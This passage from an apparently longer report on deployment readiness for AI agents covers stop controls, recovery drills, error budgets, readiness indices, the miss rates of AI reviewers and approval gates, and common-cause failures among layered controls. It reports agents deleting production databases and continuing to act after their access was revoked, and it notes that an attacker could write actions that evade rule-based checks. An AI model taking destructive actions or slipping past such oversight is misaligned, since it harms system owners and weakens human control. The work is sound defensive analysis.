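| Share of agents inventoried | Installation | agents on the list / agents found by a separate search | Inventory, credentials, cloud logs | Search only where the list came from |
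| Share of agents with a stop control | Installation | agents with the control / agents found | Inventory, settings | Count controls that nobody has tried |
| Time to detect | Performance | time of alarm − time of harmful action | Planted test events, alarm log | Plant obvious events, or warn the staff |
| Time to revoke access | Performance | time of last accepted action − time of order to stop | Cloud provider's log | Stop the clock when someone presses the button |
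| Share of recovery drills passed | Performance | drills that met both RTO and RPO / drills started | Records of all drills | Leave out abandoned drills, or restore only small databases |
| Achieved recovery time | Performance | time service works again − time it failed | Measurements of the service | Start the clock when the restore begins |
| Achieved data loss | Performance | time of failure − time of newest recovered data | Checks of restored records | Quote the backup schedule without checking the records |

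The last two rows give the figures to compare with the RTO and the RPO. The excess-privilege ratio and trace coverage describe how an organisation has configured its permissions and records, so they don't show that anyone could stop an agent or repair its damage.

Suppose a company finds 40 agents, lists 38 of them and gives all 38 a stop control. Both installation scores are 95%. In a drill, the company orders the 38 to stop, but 12 keep making changes for more than ten minutes because some services accept revoked tokens until they expire. The installation scores are still 95%, even though the stop control is too slow for nearly a third of the listed agents.

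Dehghantanha suggests "fire drills", in which staff start a safe incident, such as an endless loop, and time how long it takes to contain. The results should include the median and the slowest cases. If nine drills take 10 minutes each and one takes three hours because nobody on duty could revoke the credential, the median is 10 minutes and the mean is 27, and an owner who saw only those two figures would not know that one drill took three hours.

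The definition of a metric can change a result as much as the controls do, as with OpenAI's detection time before the Hugging Face breach. Similarly, when a gate refers a dangerous action to a person, the referral can be counted as a catch or a miss. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested automatic checks on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. One AI reviewer referred 47 of those 560 to a person. Counting such referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five of the study's conclusions. If referrals count as catches, a vendor could lower its product's miss rate by referring more actions to people, which helps only if those people read them.

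Dehghantanha also warns against letting a system evaluate its own work. An agent that has restored a database should not also confirm that the restore worked. A separate program can compare the records.

### From measurements to a release decision

Teams that run online services already have a way to use measurements to decide whether to release changes. A *service-level objective* (SLO) is a target for a service's performance, such as 99.9% availability over 30 days. The *error budget* is the amount of failure the target allows, in this example about 43 minutes of downtime. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, releases continue while the service meets its objective, and the team halts nearly all changes if the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks. Google Cloud describes a policy with earlier steps, in which automated alerts warn that the objective is at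 risk and the operations team can then ask the developers for help.

If each restart of prod-api takes 38 seconds, a 43-minute budget allows 68 restarts a month. In Google Cloud's example, ordinary errors use half the budget, which would leave 34 restarts.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the same idea to agents' decisions:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × number of decisions

The agent gets more autonomy while plenty of the error budget remains and needs more human review as the budget runs out. This makes autonomy depend on results. But at 200,000 decisions a month, an SLO of 99.9% allows 200 failures. If the agent deleted ten databases and made no other errors, it would have used 5% of its budget and could qualify for more autonomy. An error budget works well for frequent, minor failures, but severe ones need separate limits.

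Qi and colleagues provide such limits by separating mandatory requirements from metrics that a team may trade off against each other. An agent must stay below a maximum rate of rule violations and of catastrophic events (for example, fewer than 0.1% of test runs on high-risk scenarios), and its traces must be complete enough to audit. The team compares success rates, speed and cost only after the agent meets these requirements. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage Kubernetes systems, has a simpler requirement. It denies all deletions in production, however good the agent's record is.

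Averages can also hide differences that matter for a release. Suppose two agents each complete 75% of their tasks. The first succeeds on 75% of its attempts at every task, while the second always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on that task. The first agent scores 0.25 and the second scores 1. The second is easier to release because its owner can avoid giving it the tasks it fails. But an agent that fails every time also scores 1, so consistency is useful only alongside the success rate.

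Tests of single incidents have a similar limitation. *SRE-Marathon* reports that the best agents resolve up to 78.5% of the faults in SREGym, a benchmark of separate incidents, while the best score on its own test of continuous operation was 41.3 out of 100. The scores measure different things, so the difference isn't a drop in success rate. But an owner who plans to leave an agent running for months should give more weight to the continuous test.

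Qi and colleagues recommend following these tests with a shadow stage like the one in the simulated robot tests, and then a *canary release*, which gives the agent a small share of the live work. The prod-api agent might spend a month only recommending restarts, then be allowed to restart one of the twelve services, and later the others. This catches common faults while limiting the harm they do, but it is much less useful for rare ones. If one action in 20,000 is harmful and the canary release covers 2,000 actions, there is about a 90% chance that it includes no harmful action.

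Each update to the agent needs a new decision about whether it is ready. Dehghantanha suggests rerunning the security tests and blocking a release if the rate of unsafe actions rises by more than two percentage points for any type of attack. The paper's example test has 100 trials per type, which is too few for such a strict rule. If the true rate stays at 5%, chance alone would block about a fifth of releases for each type of attack. Engineers will probably start to override that many false blocks, so the rule needs more trials or a wider margin.

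Once the agent is live, automatic stop conditions can withdraw its authority before anyone notices a problem. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes limits on an agent's tool calls, changes and spending, and a *circuit breaker* that hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object or repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that prompted it. If memory use on prod-api stayed at 94% after a restart, the agent could not try again. These conditions help against repeated mistakes but would not have prevented the loss at PocketOS, where a single request deleted the volume.

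*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes checking conditions before each action, including the remaining error budget, the blast radius and the health of the services the target depends on. But during an outage, the error budget may be used up and several of those services may be failing, so the check could block the repair that would end the outage. The owner should decide in advance which repairs a person may still approve in that situation.

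### A readiness index and a checklist

Two publications from the summer of 2026 try to combine such evidence into a judgement of readiness. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, July 2026) introduced the ProofAgent Index, which scores an agent from 0 to 100 on each of four dimensions. Evaluation covers the agent's behaviour in tests, including adversarial ones. Context covers the quality of its instructions, tool descriptions and guardrails. Compliance covers legal and policy requirements, and Governance includes ownership, approval, monitoring and rollback.

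With equal weights, the index is the geometric mean of the four scores:

index = (Evaluation × Context × Compliance × Governance)^(1/4)

The index is a geometric mean, so a low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If the prod-api agent scored 95, 90, 90 and 40, with the 40 for Governance because nobody had prepared a rollback, its ordinary average would be 79 and its index 74. In the paper's test, 65 was enough for "ready with caveats" and 85 for "ready", so this agent would still be rated "ready with caveats". For this reason, the index also has *hard blocks*, which cap the score at 64 for problems such as a critical safety failure or an unresolved governance problem. Missing evidence also blocks a release.

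In August, Huo and colleagues published a checklist of ten questions. Five apply before deployment and cover whether the organisation records traces, knows the likely failures in its field, has set acceptance criteria, has tested complete workflows in a copy of the live environment, and has arranged human oversight and rollback. Three apply during early operation and cover whether it monitors traces, collects users' reports and intervenes when a task fails. The last two cover whether it stores lessons from past runs and measures how thorough its tests are.

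| | ProofAgent Index | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A score and one of four readiness bands | Answers to ten questions |
| Pass mark | 65 with caveats, 85 for full readiness | The organisation sets its own |
| Serious defect | Caps the score | No fixed rule |
| Recovery | Rollback counts towards Governance | Rollback procedures, and a record of recovery in testing |
| Validation | 12 configurations in the vendor's test software | None reported |

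The index is better at preventing a release, because strong scores elsewhere cannot offset a hard block. The checklist gives more practical guidance on what to do after release. But neither requires an organisation to run a timed restore against an RTO and an RPO, or to measure how long an agent keeps acting after someone revokes its access. An organisation could do well on both mainly by having the right documents and test scores.

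When a task fails, Huo and colleagues' checklist advises letting the agent reflect and retry, or rerunning it with corrections, before rolling back or calling a person. That is reasonable for a draft report but risky for live systems. On prod-api, a retry may repeat an action that has already taken effect or lead the agent to a more powerful tool, so a circuit breaker that hands over to a person is safer.

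### How far the two have been validated

Bousetouane tested 12 configurations, combining three models, two fields (healthcare and finance) and either weak or full instructions and safeguards. For each configuration, 25 turns of conversation produced the scores, and 10 further turns with different traps determined whether it passed. Four of the 12 passed. The paper reports an AUC of 0.98, which means the index would rank a randomly chosen passing configuration above a randomly chosen failing one about 98% of the time, with ties counting as half.

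The published scores do not support the paper's argument that readiness requires more than good behaviour in tests. All the failing configurations scored 52.04 or less on Evaluation, and all the passing ones scored 96 or more. Evaluation alone therefore has an AUC of 1, but the paper reports 0.80. The full index did slightly worse than Evaluation because high scores on the other dimensions raised one failing configuration to 80.00, the same score as a passing one. The paper also credits the hard-block cap with raising the index's AUC from 0.97 to 0.98, although the cap didn't change any of the 12 scores. An error in the tables might explain these discrepancies, but until Bousetouane resolves them, the reported AUC of 0.98 is weak evidence for the index.

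The test also couldn't show whether governance matters, because its outcome measure was another test of behaviour. A rollback plan doesn't help an agent avoid a trap, but it may shorten an outage, and the study did not measure how long outages lasted. Bousetouane discloses working for the company that develops the index.

A larger test of 10,000 turns is more informative about how to set up an agent. Full instructions and safeguards reduced the share of turns with a defect from 65.7% to 17.8%, and from 49.8% to 0.5% for the mid-sized model. The weakest model still failed in 52.1% of turns, so good instructions did not make up for a poor model. Bousetouane changed the instructions, tool descriptions and guardrails together, so it is unclear which helped most. The test's traps were also deliberately difficult, so these are not failure rates for ordinary work.

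Huo and colleagues base their checklist on existing research and report no test of it. They acknowledge that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. Most of the checklist's questions are sensible, but neither publication tests whether organisations that do well on its criteria have fewer or shorter outages.

### A calculation of remaining risk

A readiness score doesn't measure how much damage an owner should expect. Suppose an organisation's agents attempt 200,000 actions a month, 10 of them harmful. Permissions stop 60% of the harmful actions, the approval gate misses 17% of the rest (the rate in Anthropic's own test), and staff cannot recover from 10% of those that get through.

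unrecovered events a year = 10 × 12 × 40% × 17% × 10% ≈ 0.8

Of 120 harmful attempts a year, 48 get past the permissions, about 8 of those get past the gate, and 0.8 cause damage that staff cannot repair. Monitoring affects this last figure, because staff can repair more if they find out sooner. If the events are independent, the organisation has a 44% chance of getting through a year without irreparable damage. A year without such damage is therefore poor evidence that its controls are better than these figures.

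If the agents attempt four times as many actions and the harmful share stays the same, the expected number of unrecovered events rises to about 3.3 a year, and the chance of a year without one falls to about 4%. To keep the expected number at 0.8, the controls together would have to let through a quarter of the share of harmful actions they let through before. The organisation could do this by reducing the gate's miss rate from 17% to about 4%, or by halving both the miss rate and the share of damage it can't repair.

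By this measure, agents are outpacing the controls if harmful attempts grow by a larger factor than the controls' combined failure rate falls. If attempts quadruple and the failure rate only halves, unrecovered events double to 1.6 a year, even though each action has become safer. Harmful attempts can also increase without more activity. An agent that gains permission to edit a payments database can do more damage with the same number of tool calls.

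These inputs are invented except for the 17% miss rate, which is uncertain. Its confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% gives between 0.4 and 1.4 unrecovered events a year. With the 70% miss rate that Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous requests, the result would be 3.4, slightly more than if the number of actions quadrupled. An organisation therefore needs to measure its gate's miss rate on its own work before relying on this estimate.

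### When one misunderstanding defeats several controls

Multiplying the failure rates assumes that the controls fail independently. Suppose someone labels a live database as a test copy. That one mistake defeats all three controls, because the permissions let agents delete test copies, the reviewer approves the deletion based on the same label, and the backup program skips test copies to save money.

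If 2% of the 120 harmful attempts a year come from such labels, they cause 2.4 unrecovered events on their own:

120 × 2% + 120 × 98% × 40% × 17% × 10% ≈ 3.2

A labeling mistake behind one harmful attempt in 50 therefore raises the risk almost as much as quadrupling the number of actions. It also changes which improvement would help most. Making the gate four times better would reduce the total only to about 2.6, while correcting the labels would bring it back to about 0.8.

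Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual arithmetic in favour of layers, in which two safeguards that each fail one time in ten fail together one time in a hundred. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, adds a term for the shared cause. In simple notation:

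chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Here c is the chance that a shared cause defeats both safeguards, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each fails independently otherwise. If q₁ and q₂ are both 10%, raising c from 0 to 1% raises the chance that both fail from 1% to about 2%.

Yang measured this effect in automatic reviewers. Two AI reviewers each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When one of those reviewers was combined with a set of fixed rules, which alone missed 13.4%, the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. By Yang's measure, two AI reviewers were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent ones.

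If this carried over to the earlier calculation, a second AI reviewer with a 17% miss rate would reduce unrecovered events from 0.8 a year to between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.14 if the reviewers' errors were independent. A second reviewer is still worthwhile if it is cheap.

A reviewer's accuracy alone also doesn't show how much the reviewer would add to existing controls. Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, which reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when referrals to a person counted as misses. But the extra rules stopped nothing that the original rules and three AI reviewers together had let through. A buyer should therefore test a new control alongside the existing ones and count what only the new one catches.

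These results have limits. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections of test actions and improved them using another. On the third, which the developers had not used, the rules missed 52.9%. Nobody in the test tried to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Yang couldn't tell how much of the overlap between AI reviewers came from shared weaknesses and how much came from some actions being harder to judge.

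Overlapping mistakes also occur in software written by people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, which again found many shared failures. Using another company's model as the second reviewer may therefore help less than the system's owner expects.

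It is better to combine controls that rely on different information. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends safeguards that differ in what they measure, how they act or where they get their power. For a database, the equivalent is a storage provider that refuses to delete any backup for 30 days. That rule works even if someone has mislabelled the database, but only if the backup exists, so the program that makes the backups should ignore the label too.

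### What 300 successful drills can show

An organisation can check some of these rates with drills, but a run of successes proves less than it seems to. If each drill has a chance p of failing, the chance that n drills all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a series of drills produces no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of drills. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. After ten, it could be as high as 26% (the rule is less accurate for small numbers and would give 30%). A company that reports a perfect record in recovery drills should therefore also report how many it has held.

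Some release criteria are demanding under this rule. Qi and colleagues give the example of requiring that catastrophic events occur in fewer than 0.1% of test runs. To support that claim, a team would need about 3,000 runs without a catastrophic event. A simulator can produce that many quickly, but a team running one full recovery drill a day would need more than eight years.

Evidence can also expire before enough of it has accumulated. If the agent or its tools change every two months and each change makes earlier drills irrelevant, daily drills provide only about 60 relevant results, which are still consistent with a failure rate of 5%. The organisation can keep some results after each change. A new model doesn't affect whether last night's backup is readable, but it may affect how quickly a stop order takes effect.

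The rule assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real failures. Restoring the same small database 300 times provides little evidence about restoring a large one, and all 300 drills may succeed because the same experienced engineer ran them. Real failures also often come in clusters. Pan, Hong and Xie analysed how often test drivers had to take over from the software in self-driving cars in California between 2017 and 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling slightly, but once they allowed for the uneven spread of the events, the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

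Fewer drills can still be useful. About 30 successful drills in a row would support the assumption that staff can recover from at least 90% of harmful actions, if the drills covered the same mix of damage as real incidents. At one drill a week, this would take about seven months.
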